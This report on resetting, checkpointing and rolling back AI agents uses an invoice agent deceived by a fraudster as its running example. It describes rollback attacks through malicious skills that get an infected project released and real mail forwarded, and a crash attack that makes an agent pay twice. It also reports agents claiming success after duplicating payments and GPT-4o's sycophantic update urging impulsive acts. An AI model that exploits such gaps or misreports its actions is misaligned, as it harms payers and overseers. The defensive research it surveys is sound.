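A reset returns the model to the current system's starting point, which may differ from the one the agent started with. OpenAI released the flattering update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and did not announce it proactively because it expected the change to be subtle. A user who opened a new chat on 26 April with the same words as on 23 April was therefore talking to a different model, because the update had changed $\theta$.

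The provider can also change $s$. Late on 27 April, OpenAI altered ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery, which changed the starting point of new chats again. Operators who need a stable baseline can request a dated version of a model, where the provider offers one, and keep their own prompts and settings under version control.

The software that runs the model also affects its output. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only this software changed. A provider can change this software without altering the weights or the prompt.

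### The same odds but not the same answer

If all three conditions hold, the model has the same probabilities as on its first day, but it can still give a different answer because the software draws each token at random. The *temperature* setting controls this randomness, and if an operator sets it to zero, the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, the answers often differ in practice, although they should be identical.

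Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Such differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result:

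$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. The probabilities for one user's answer therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. After Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test on a smaller model.

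Like batching, reusing a cache can change an answer, even when the cache matches the text perfectly. *Same Request, Different Answer* sent each request to the server alone, and the answer could still depend on whether the server had processed the whole text or reused part of it from the cache. Fixing the random seed makes the sampling repeatable but doesn't remove these numerical differences, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

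The rounding differences don't restore any of the deleted conversation, because they carry no information about the fraudster's email. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), they are negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. If a reset agent gives the right account a probability near 1, rounding will barely change that. If it gives two accounts nearly equal probabilities, its choice may vary from one run to the next.

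An overseer therefore can't confirm a reset by comparing answers to one question. Suppose a fresh agent accepts a fraudulent email one time in 20. It would reject all ten fraudulent emails in a test about 60% of the time, and the company could easily conclude that the reset had cured a weakness that even a fresh agent has.

### Behaviour that the weights produce again

A reset also restores the tendencies the model started with, some of which appear only after many turns. Anthropic's May 2025 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4 describes an example. The company connected two copies of the model and gave them almost no instructions beyond phrases such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations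 had turned to themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in each of 200 transcripts, about 96 times on average.

Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning one that a system tends towards from many different starting points. It did not intentionally train the model to do this. Each conversation started with an empty context, so the pattern can't have carried over from an earlier one. The model also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of Anthropic's automated safety tests, even though it had a specific task or role in them.

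Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found less dramatic versions in other models. They had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for up to 20 turns and converted each response into a list of numbers representing its content and style. Each model's final responses formed a group, and they were typically closer to each other than to the nearest other model's group. Some repeated runs with new random seeds ended in the same region, as did debates without assigned sides. When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's usual end point, but to different degrees. GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily, while Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted little and had a strong effect on its partners.

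The end state therefore depends on both the weights and the other participant. The experiments were mostly conversations between models, and a person with a task to finish will usually keep the discussion on topic. But two agents that exchange messages about cash flow for weeks without a human reader are closer to the experimental conditions. Resetting them delays the pattern but doesn't remove their tendency to fall into it.

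Newer models have different tendencies. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the most common topics when copies of a model talk freely for 30 turns. Claude Sonnet 4 most often discussed consciousness, in about 72% of conversations, while Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself, in about half. *Section 7* of the notes reports that Mythos Preview most often discussed uncertainty, and that 55% of its conversations ended in coherent loops of comments about the conversation rather than in bliss or emoji.

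### Personas that users bring back

Sometimes the user undoes the reset. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes people who believed they had awakened a distinct personality in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. These personas wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own awareness. When a chat ended, its user could re-create the persona from saved text. Lopez calls a file that defines one persona a "spore", and a short prompt meant to call up such personas in general a "seed". Users shared both online, along with guides to making them. Lopez tried a few seeds and found they worked about half the time, even on the newer GPT-5.

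The evidence comes from one person's search through hundreds of Reddit accounts, so it can't show how common this was, and many of Lopez's ideas about what the personas want are speculative. But the mechanism is simple, since the reset worked and the user then pasted much of the old state back into the context. The provider could not have prevented this by clearing every chat and stored memory, because the text was on the user's own computer or a public website.

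Changing the model helps only partly here. Lopez saw the phenomenon subside after OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, probably because that model produced such personas without any special prompt. But users could take their saved text elsewhere, and CivAI's *Parasitic AI* mentions moves from GPT-4o to Claude. Users also campaigned for GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it within days. To stop a persona that depends on pasted text, the provider needs a model that declines to adopt it.

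### Going back to an earlier model

Clearing the conversation can't fix a problem in the weights, because every new chat uses the same weights. The provider has to change them, as OpenAI did with the flattering update. The update included several changes, among them a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The resulting model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

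By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday began rolling back to the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

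OpenAI's rollback restored the earlier model but not users' conversations. If a user reopened a chat from that weekend, the restored model would have continued from several days of flattering replies, and the contextual drag experiments suggest that such text can itself influence a model's replies. Recovery in that case requires both the old weights and a new conversation.

Only the provider can take this step, and it has to notice the problem first. OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Rolling back also gives up the new version's improvements, which in this case included attempts to make better use of memory and fresher data.

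### Bing and the five-turn limit

An overseer can also reset every conversation on a schedule, before anything has visibly gone wrong. Microsoft did this in February 2023 with Bing's chat feature, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, as Microsoft (2023) later disclosed. Within a week of the launch, the chatbot had behaved erratically in several long conversations. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* quotes Microsoft as saying that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into unhelpful responses in the wrong tone.

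Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* then announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and clicking a broom icon cleared the context "so the model won't get confused". Microsoft said that most users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had more than 50 messages.

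The limit applied to every conversation, so Microsoft did not have to work out which ones were going wrong or why. The limit could also prevent behaviour that needs many turns to develop. In a roughly similar case, when Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 end their conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns, typically without reaching the blissful stage.

But users wanted longer chats, and Microsoft began relaxing the limit the following week, raising it to six turns per session and 60 a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. Five turns may be enough for a web search, but an agent that reads mail, checks a supplier's details and pays an invoice could use them up on its first task.

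A harness can instead wait for signs of trouble before restarting the conversation. *ERGO* (2025) describes a method that measures how uncertain the model is about its next words. When the uncertainty jumps, the software combines the user's messages into one new prompt and starts again. The method improved average performance by 56.6% over ordinary multi-turn conversations. It would be less useful against the false bank account, because a model can be certain of a false fact.

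### What a reset costs

The most obvious drawback is lost work. The invoice agent may have compared three weeks of delivery notes, and a new agent would have to repeat the comparison. If the only record of a payment was in the conversation, the new agent could also pay the same invoice again.

A reset also removes instructions that should still apply, including the clerk's warning about Brandt's new account. If the stored note is still wrong, the reset leaves the company worse off. The company should correct the note before the reset and repeat every instruction that still applies afterwards.

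The conversation is also evidence, and it may be the only record of whether anyone approved the change of account. Before clearing anything, the harness should save a copy where the agent can't reach it. The copy should include the encrypted reasoning, which the provider may be able to read.

For many tasks, clearing the conversation helps more than it hurts. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that models did 39% worse on average when users revealed a task over several messages than when they stated it all at once. Putting the same pieces together in a single message avoided most of the loss, so restarting with a complete statement of the task can improve the work. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), resetting the context beat keeping all of it in 33 of 36 comparisons, by an average of 15.9 percentage points. Many of those tasks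 were selected from ones that models had often failed with the full context. On 100 coding tasks not selected this way, the gain was smaller, from 83% to 92%.

A company can reduce the losses by carrying some information over, but that information can contain the error. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, deleting the conversation restored normal answers in all 14 combinations, rebuilding the context from established facts did so in 12, and replacing the conversation with a neutral summary did so in 11. A list of paid invoices taken from the bank's records is therefore safer to give the new agent than the old agent's account of what it did.

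## What does a checkpoint restore, and what does it leave behind?

A rollback is less drastic than a reset because the agent keeps what it had at the checkpoint. It works only if the saved parts are consistent with each other and the agent doesn't depend on anything the checkpoint leaves out.

### Two agents and one consistent moment

Computer scientists met this problem decades ago in systems of programs that exchange messages. If each program saves checkpoints on its own schedule, the checkpoints may not match. Suppose the invoice agent and the agent that forecasts the company's cash flow work this way for a day.

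| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:00 | Both agents start, and each saves its initial state |
| 9:00 | The invoice agent tells the forecasting agent about a payment |
| 10:00 | The forecasting agent saves a checkpoint |
| 11:00 | The forecasting agent tells the invoice agent how much cash is left |
| 12:00 | The invoice agent saves a checkpoint |
| 13:00 | The invoice agent reports another payment |
| 14:00 | The invoice agent fails |

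The company returns the invoice agent to 12:00. The agent now has no record of its 13:00 message, but the forecast already includes it. To remove it from the forecast, the company has to return the forecasting agent to 10:00. That is before the forecasting agent sent its 11:00 message, which the invoice agent's 12:00 checkpoint includes, so the invoice agent has to go back to 8:00. That is before the invoice agent sent its 9:00 message, which the forecasting agent's 10:00 checkpoint includes, so the forecasting agent has to go back to 8:00 too. Researchers call this the *domino effect*. After one failure, both agents have lost the whole day's work, even though each had saved a checkpoint during the day.

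In 1985 K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published a way to take matching snapshots of programs that exchange messages. One program saves its state, then sends its partners a marker before any other message. Each program that receives its first marker saves its own state and passes the marker on. The snapshot also includes messages still in transit. As long as messages arrive in the order they were sent, no program's saved state will show that it received a message that the sender's saved state doesn't show as sent.

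The same idea applies inside a single agent. Wu and colleagues, in *Safe to Resume?*, treat the conversation, the files and each subagent (a helper that an agent starts for part of its task) as separate components, because each can change while the others stay the same. Let $H(C)$ be the set of events reflected in the components that checkpoint $C$ covers, and let $e_a \prec e_b$ mean that event $e_a$ helped to cause event $e_b$. The checkpoint is consistent if, for all events in those components,

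$$e_b \in H(C) \ \text{ and } \ e_a \prec e_b \quad \Longrightarrow \quad e_a \in H(C)$$

A checkpoint breaks this rule if the saved conversation includes a test pass for a corrected file but the saved copy of that file lacks the correction.

A company can coordinate the checkpoints of agents it runs itself. CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, saves a team's progress and its members' memory in one checkpoint. If another firm ran the forecasting agent, the company could only send a correction and hope the agent applied it.

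### Where products draw the boundary

Wu and colleagues examined 12 checkpointing systems and sorted them by recovery boundary. Some restore only what the agent framework manages, such as messages and progress through a workflow. Coding agents usually restore project files as well, and sandbox services restore the agent's whole sandbox. None of the products below restores anything in the outside world.

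| Product | What it can restore | When it saves | What it leaves as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results, pending steps | After every step of the workflow | Files and running programs |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs, agents' memory | By default, after each task | Files and running programs |
| Claude Code | Files changed with its editing tools, the conversation, or both | Before each prompt that starts a turn | Files that only shell commands changed; most subagent edits |
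| Cline | Project files, the conversation, or both | After each file change or command | Running programs; files outside the project |
| Hermes | Project files and the latest turn of the conversation | Before file edits and destructive commands, if switched on | Earlier turns; running programs; files over 10 MB |
| E2B | All files and memory of a sandbox, including running programs | When the developer's code requests it | Anything the harness keeps outside the sandbox |

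These boundaries can be hard for a user to see. According to Anthropic's *Checkpointing*, which documents Claude Code, whether rewinding restores a file depends on how the agent changed it. If the agent has edited the supplier list with its editing tools, rewinding also undoes later changes to the list by shell commands. If only shell commands changed the list, rewinding does not restore it. For most subagents, rewinding restores only files that the main agent had already edited. It normally leaves out changes made by hand or by another session running at the same time. Anthropic advises users to keep such files under version control, for example with Git.

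If a user rewinds both the conversation and the files, then exits before sending another prompt, the removed messages return when the session resumes, but the files stay restored. The agent then reads about edits that are no longer on disk. This mismatch is normal in the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, because its rewind function is designed to restore files but not the conversation.

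Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that when Hermes, an open-source agent, restores a project's files, it also undoes the last turn of the conversation. But if a user restores files from ten turns ago, the conversation still goes back only one turn. Hermes also skips any file that the user has edited since the agent last wrote it, unless the user asks for a full restore. This protects the user's work, but the restored project can contain a mix of old and new files. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, Gemini CLI matches files and conversation more closely by restoring them together, and then proposes the original tool call again. Checkpoints are off by default in both products.

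A tool may also delete a checkpoint before it is needed. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the latest 100 checkpoints of a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Hermes keeps 20 per project. A busy agent could exceed either count well within the three weeks between the false email and Brandt's call, leaving the company no clean state to return to. LangGraph and Cline set no such limit by default, and E2B keeps snapshots until someone deletes them.

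Cline's *Checkpoints* says that with checkpoints "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero", and that they make it practical to approve edits and commands automatically. This is reasonable for a bad edit to a source file, but wrong for a command that sends an email or changes a database elsewhere, because Cline's checkpoints can't reverse those actions.

### How much does the agent need back?

In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a checkpoint leaves out part of an agent's state. They recorded successful agent runs, replayed each one with a single crash at a random point, and restored different parts of the state.

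After a crash during code repair tasks, restoring only the conversation led to a correct result in 9% of cases, and restoring the files as well raised this to 100%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks, restoring both was enough in only 28% of cases with Claude Code and 42% with another agent. Many of these tasks depend on a program running in the background, which the crash had stopped.

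In a replay, the model can't notice that something is missing and repair it, so the researchers also ran 50 of the command-line tasks with a live model. Restoring only the conversation succeeded in 28% of tasks, compared with 6% in the replay. But restoring both the conversation and the files succeeded in 34%, down from 48% in the replay, because some of the model's repairs disturbed the environment further.

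Rollback without a crash creates the opposite problem, since the old program is still running. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that the program's memory still holds file contents that no longer exist on disk. If the company restores the supplier spreadsheet but leaves the payment script running, the script may keep using the false account it loaded earlier.

Saving everything after every turn can be very slow. When 96 sandboxes shared one server, it made Claude Code's command-line tasks take up to 3.78 times as long, which was slower than restarting each crashed task from the beginning. Crab saves only what has changed. It monitors the operating system for changes to files and programs, and it found none in up to 87% of turns. It also does most of its saving while the agent waits for the model's next answer. With Crab, every task recovered correctly and took at most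 1.9% longer than it would have without a crash.

DeltaBox instead makes each checkpoint faster. On code repair tasks, a typical step changed about 12% of the memory of running programs and 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox freezes the current files and writes later changes to a new layer on top, so it can undo them by switching back to the old layer. It also keeps frozen copies of running programs, from which it can quickly start new ones. Saving a checkpoint took about 11 milliseconds and restoring one took about 2, compared with 1,072 and 425 for E2B on the same tasks.

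Overhead is therefore becoming a weak reason to leave files or running programs out of a checkpoint. However, these tests involved agents that return to earlier states many times within one task. DeltaBox deletes snapshots that the search can no longer use, whereas a company preparing for a call like Brandt's needs to store them for weeks.

### The state after a rollback

Wu and colleagues describe the result of a rollback with a simple model. An agent system has components $P_1, \dots, P_n$, and a checkpoint covers a subset of them, $K$. Everything that the system can affect but not restore, such as banks and mailboxes, belongs to the outside world $W$. After a rollback, the agent resumes from a mixture of three parts:

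$$X = \{\, s_i : P_i \in K \,\} \;\cup\; \{\, r_j : P_j \notin K \,\} \;\cup\; \{\, W_{\text{now}} \,\}$$

Here $s_i$ is the saved state of a covered component, $r_j$ is whatever state an uncovered component has after the rollback, and $W_{\text{now}}$ is the outside world as it is now.

If $K$ contains the invoice agent's conversation and files but not its stored memory, the agent resumes with the old account in the spreadsheet, the new one in the note on Brandt, and a payment the bank has already sent. No uninterrupted run could have produced this combination. Restoring an E2B snapshot may also restore the note, but it can't change $W$.

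Wu and colleagues argue that a secure rollback has to preserve *execution continuity*. Whatever the agent carries across the rollback, such as approvals, test results and assumptions, has to be a combination that could occur in a valid run without a rollback. They identify five ways this can fail.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example with the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete internal state coverage | The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs | The spreadsheet goes back to the old account, but the note on Brandt does not |
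| Inconsistent checkpoint state | Restored parts come from different moments | The conversation records a corrected spreadsheet, but the file predates the correction |
| External state mismatch | The restored state relies on an outside fact that has since changed | The agent sends a payment report to a manager who has left the company |
| Unbound nondeterministic replay | The agent repeats a step with a different result, but an approval of the first result still counts | The agent recalculates an invoice and pays a new amount under the old approval |
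| Unrecorded external effects | The agent loses its record of something it did outside | The agent sees a paid invoice as unpaid |

### A scan result that outlives the scanned files

Wu and colleagues turned the first of these failures into an attack on Hermes. The user asks the agent to remove malicious code from a project, check the result and prepare it for release. The agent also uses a skill (a file of instructions for a type of task) that an attacker has written.

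1. Just before the agent removes the malicious code, Hermes saves a checkpoint. It contains the infected version of the project, $X_M$.
2. The agent removes the code, which gives the clean version $X_C$. A trusted security check examines $X_C$ and passes it. The agent keeps this result, $V_C$, outside the checkpoint.
3. The skill tells the agent to load a file that doesn't exist, so the release fails. It recommends returning to the checkpoint from before the changes and then resuming the release. The user follows this advice.
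4. The project is now $X_M$ again, but the agent still has $V_C$. It treats the check as complete and releases the infected version.

The checkpoint is an exact copy and the security check did pass, but on different files, so the attacker doesn't need to forge anything. The attack works only if the user chooses that checkpoint and the agent accepts the earlier result without repeating the check. Both seem plausible, since the skill's advice reads like ordinary guidance on recovering from errors, and a recent tool for detecting malicious skills did not flag it.

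A second attack used Cline's option to restore only the conversation. The agent had permission to set up mail forwarding on a test mailbox. It did so, then switched to a real mailbox to look something up, where a malicious tool caused an error. The user rolled the conversation back to before the forwarding step, but the mail service stayed on the real mailbox. The agent repeated the step and began forwarding real mail.

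In both cases, the agent's record did not identify precisely enough what it applied to. If the scan result had included the exact version of the files, a program could have compared it with the restored version and rejected the result. Wu and colleagues recommend recording concrete times, versions and identities. They found 1,357 time-dependent references in the runs they analysed, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". After a rollback, such phrases can refer to something else.

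### How often rollbacks fail

To see how common the five failures are, the researchers ran 347 tasks from two benchmarks in each of five products, or 1,735 runs in total. In each run they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the product's own rollback function and checked for all five failures. The table shows the percentage of runs in which they found each one, calculated from their counts.

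| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coverage | 86 | 95 | 73 | 82 | 0 | 67 |
| Inconsistent checkpoint | 0 | 0 | 69 | 72 | 0 | 28 |
| External mismatch | 29 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 16 | 11 |
| Unbound replay | 66 | 80 | 63 | 79 | 50 | 68 |
| Unrecorded effect | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 2 |

The failures depend on what each checkpoint covers. LangGraph and CrewAI save their own state at a single moment, so it is consistent, but they don't save files. Hermes and Cline also save files, but can restore them to a different moment from the conversation. E2B avoids both problems by saving files and memory together, but replays still went differently in half of its runs.

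Wu and colleagues counted a state as relevant to security if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. That includes many ordinary errors, so these figures don't mean that most rollbacks are dangerous. However, the researchers also built attacks from a sample of 30 failures, using malicious skills, and all 30 worked. Few of the benchmark tasks had lasting effects outside the sandbox, so a company whose agent makes payments can't rely on the low figure for unrecorded effects. The table also doesn't rank the products, because E2B doesn't save automatically and its results depend on how often the developer saves. The researchers took a snapshot after every tool call, and a developer who saves less often would lose more work.

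### Rewinding the conversation and the files together

So far the person rolling back has been an overseer. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, let the agent do it. Every time the model makes a decision, their software saves a pair

$$d_t = (c_t, s_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the agent's context and $s_t$ is the state of its project folder. An agent that gets stuck reads a list of its checkpoints, chooses one and writes a short note about what it has learned. The software restores both halves of the pair and adds the note to the restored context. It copies the model's earlier outputs from a log instead of generating them again, so the steps before the checkpoint can't come out differently. As in the coding products, it can't undo network requests or anything else outside the folder.

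The researchers tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden, ordered list of 5 to 12 requirements. After each attempt, the agent learned only the first requirement it had missed. In one task, it had to repair a library for astronomical images and leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. It ran a tool with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files. An agent that carried on could not recreate them exactly. An agent that started over got the files back but lost its repairs, and failed in all 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment just before it ran the tool, kept its repairs and finished the task.

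GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the 82 tasks when it carried on after a failed attempt and 87.8% with AgentRewind. The researchers had built these tasks around requirements that affect one another and operations that are hard to undo, which favours rewinding. The gain was much smaller on the existing Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 78.7% to 83.1%. In a stricter comparison, they continued each of 50 failed runs both ways, and 8% succeeded by carrying on and 30% with AgentRewind.

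Zhuang and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time.

| What happens when the agent rewinds | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Files and conversation go back, and the note is added | 87.8 |
| Only the files go back, and the note is added | 65.9 |
| Files and conversation go back, without a note | 51.2 |
| Only the conversation goes back, and the note is added | 43.9 |
| No rewinding | 62.2 |

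Restoring the conversation without the files was much worse than not rewinding. The agent resumed from a point before its changes, but the changes were still on disk. Wu and colleagues describe this mixed state, and here it hurt the agent's work without any attacker. Claude Code and Cline both let users restore only the conversation. This is a poor way to undo a mistake, but it suits a user who wants to keep the new files and start a new discussion about them.

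### Which lessons should survive?

The note also mattered a great deal, since without it the agent can repeat the mistake. But a note written before a rollback may describe things that the rollback has undone. In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe this dilemma for the agent's history of tool calls. Keeping the history can mislead the agent about the restored state, while discarding it loses the evidence of what failed. Their software stores a description of each checkpoint and the outcomes of earlier attempts separately from the saved state, and gives both to the agent after a rollback.

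Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, tried to settle which information may cross over. In their method, *rollback-induced reflection*, the agent can ask for a rollback but doesn't decide on it. A second copy of the same model, the reviewer, judges whether the current attempt is still worth pursuing. It also steps in on its own at intervals, sooner if the attempt looks doubtful. If it decides to go back, a selector looks for the latest checkpoint that no longer contains the cause of the failure, so that the agent keeps as much good work as possible. The rollback from step $t$ to step $r$ is then

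$$(s_t, h_t, \mathcal{M}) \;\longrightarrow\; (s_r, h_r, \mathcal{M}^+)$$

The environment $s$ and the history $h$ return to their earlier state, but the memory $\mathcal{M}$ is updated to $\mathcal{M}^+$. The updated memory holds the goal, facts about how the environment works, the milestones of earlier attempts and the reason for the latest failure. It leaves out the agent's current situation, which the agent has to read from the restored state.

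If an agent found a key in a drawer and picked it up before the rollback, its memory may keep the fact that the key was in the drawer, but not that the agent is holding it. If an observation depended on an action that the rollback undid, the agent should treat it as a record of the past and check it again.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with three models on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require tools. For each model, average success was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than with the best competing method. On the science tasks, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 67.9% without any recovery method, 69.4% with rollback only, 70.5% with reflection only and 76.8% with both. As in AgentRewind, restoring the state and keeping the lesson worked better together than separately. On the tool questions, however, an approach that only reflects on past failures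 did slightly better with the strongest model, Qwen3.8-27B.

These lessons come from the model that made the mistake, and the rules sort them by type, not by source. That is reasonable when an agent has used the wrong setting or searched the wrong room, but riskier after a fraud. A lesson such as "Suppliers sometimes change banks, and Brandt has done so" looks like a fact about the environment, so it could be saved to memory and bring the deception back into a clean checkpoint. The failures in both studies' benchmarks were honest mistakes, so the results don't show how often a planted falsehood would get through.

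Carrying nothing over isn't safe either, because the restored agent could fall for the same email again. The company can instead write the note itself, based on what Brandt said on the phone, and keep the agent's summary for the investigation.

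## Can actions in the outside world be undone?

Rolling back the invoice agent doesn't bring back the money it sent to the fraudster. Computer scientists call this the *output commit problem*. A program can return to an earlier state after a crash, but that doesn't unprint a page or reverse a bank transfer. So before a program releases any output, it has to make sure it will never need to return to a state from before the release. The usual solution is to save everything needed to rebuild the current state before sending the payment, so that after a crash the program resumes with the payment on record. This doesn't help an overseer who discovers three weeks later that the payment was a mistake.

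### Which actions can be undone

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) classifies the effects of an agent's tools by whether a later action can undo them and whether software can delay them. How long an effect can be undone also matters to an overseer who finds an error late. The table sorts some of the invoice agent's possible actions this way.

| Action | Class | What the company can do | What remains |
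|---|---|---|---|
| Changes an account number in the spreadsheet | Reversible | Restore the old version | Nothing, if nobody has used the file |
| Schedules a payment for Friday | Reversible for a time | Cancel it before Friday | Nothing |
| Pays Brandt twice for one invoice | Compensable | Ask for a refund, or deduct the sum from the next invoice | Extra entries in both companies' books, perhaps a fee |
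| Pays a fraudster, who withdraws the money | Irreversible | Pay Brandt again and try to recover the loss elsewhere | The loss |
| Emails the fraudster a list of coming payments | Irreversible | Warn the suppliers on the list | The fraudster has the list |

An action can move from one class to another. The payment to the fraudster is reversible while it is only scheduled, compensable while the bank can still recover the money, and irreversible once the account is empty. A harness that labels every payment as compensable therefore relies on every recipient being honest and reachable.

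### How a restored agent pays twice

Restoring an agent can also add new effects to the old ones. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe how a dishonest payee could exploit this:

1. A user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent generates a random reference number, and the bank makes the transfer.
2. The agent asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. The service returns a malformed reply, which crashes the agent.
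3. The agent framework automatically restores the agent to a checkpoint from just before the transfer.
4. The restored agent has no record of the transfer, so it makes the transfer again with a new reference number. The bank has never seen this number and sends another $500.

Bob can crash the agent again for a third payment. Each transfer has its own reference and looks legitimate in the bank's records.

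Services normally prevent such duplicates with an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request. If $K$ is the set of keys that the server has already processed, a request with key $k$ has this result:

$$\text{result}(k) = \begin{cases} \text{carry out the request and add } k \text{ to } K & \text{if } k \notin K \\ \text{return the stored reply} & \text{if } k \in K \end{cases}$$

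A retry is harmless as long as it carries the same key. Ordinary programs can ensure this by saving the key before they send the request or by recomputing it from the same data. A restored agent rewrites its request from scratch, so the wording may change even at temperature zero, and any random reference number will be different.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on a simulated bank, using Claude Code with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. Duplicate payments occurred in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without. The test was small and the checkpoint was always in the worst place, so it shows that restoring causes the duplicates but not how often they occur in real use. The researchers also found reports of repeated tool calls or similar faults for all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

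The defence they propose, ACRFence, would sit between the agent and its tools and keep a log of every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log. It would ignore fields that naturally vary, such as reference numbers and times, and look at those that express the purpose, such as the amount and the recipient. There are three possible outcomes:

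- If the new call means the same as a logged one, the agent receives the old reply and the bank receives nothing.
- If the call differs, for example because it names another recipient, ACRFence blocks it until someone explicitly declares a new branch of the task.
- If the call reuses an approval that has already served its purpose, ACRFence tells the agent so before the call goes out.

Zheng and colleagues have not yet built this. They acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a call and that an attacker could deceive it.

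### When the reply never arrives

An agent can also pay twice without being restored to an earlier state. If the bank's reply gets lost, the agent has to decide whether to send the payment again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested frontier models in this situation, instructing them to act exactly once. The models duplicated the request in 0.5% of episodes when they could immediately check whether the first one had gone through, in 56% when the first one was still on its way, and in 74% when the network had delivered it twice.

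Better reasoning can't fully solve this. If the agent checks the bank after an hour and finds no payment, it can't tell whether the request was lost or is only delayed, so it must risk either paying Brandt twice by resending it or leaving Brandt unpaid. Li proves that no policy based only on checking can guarantee exactly one payment unless there is a known limit on the delay.

Letting agents attach an idempotency key to every request reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. The choice of harness made little difference. Agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something, so the company would have to check its bank statement for double payments rather than rely on the agent's reports.

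A company can also have its payment tool, rather than the model, create the key. The tool could build it from the supplier's number and the invoice number, which stay the same however the agent words its request. The tool would need an exception for invoices paid in instalments, and the bank would have to honour such keys. The keys would prevent duplicate payments, but not a first payment to a fraudster.

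### Holding actions back

Software can avoid the need to undo an action by delaying it. *Cordon*, a system by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), does this for a whole task at a time. The agent's changes to files go into a private copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real. Messages, payments and other outward actions go into an *outbox*, where they wait. Meanwhile, Cordon records which results led to which actions. When the task is finished, it checks everything together and either releases the whole set or discards it. In symbols, it commits a task $T$ only under three conditions:

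$$\text{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \text{valid}(T, C_t) \wedge \text{staged}(E) \wedge \text{recoverable}(W, D)$$

Here $C_t$ stands for the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy. $E$ is the set of outward actions, all of which must still be in the outbox, and $W$ and $D$ are the files written and deleted.

Checking the whole task can reveal harm that checking each step separately would miss. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises it and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is routine, but the message may leak the key.

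Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks built to end in a harmful action. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Imitations of existing defences, such as checks on single tool calls, stopped 14 in time and detected another five afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45, but the researchers had designed the tasks around the kinds of risk that its rules cover, which makes the perfect score less impressive. On two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

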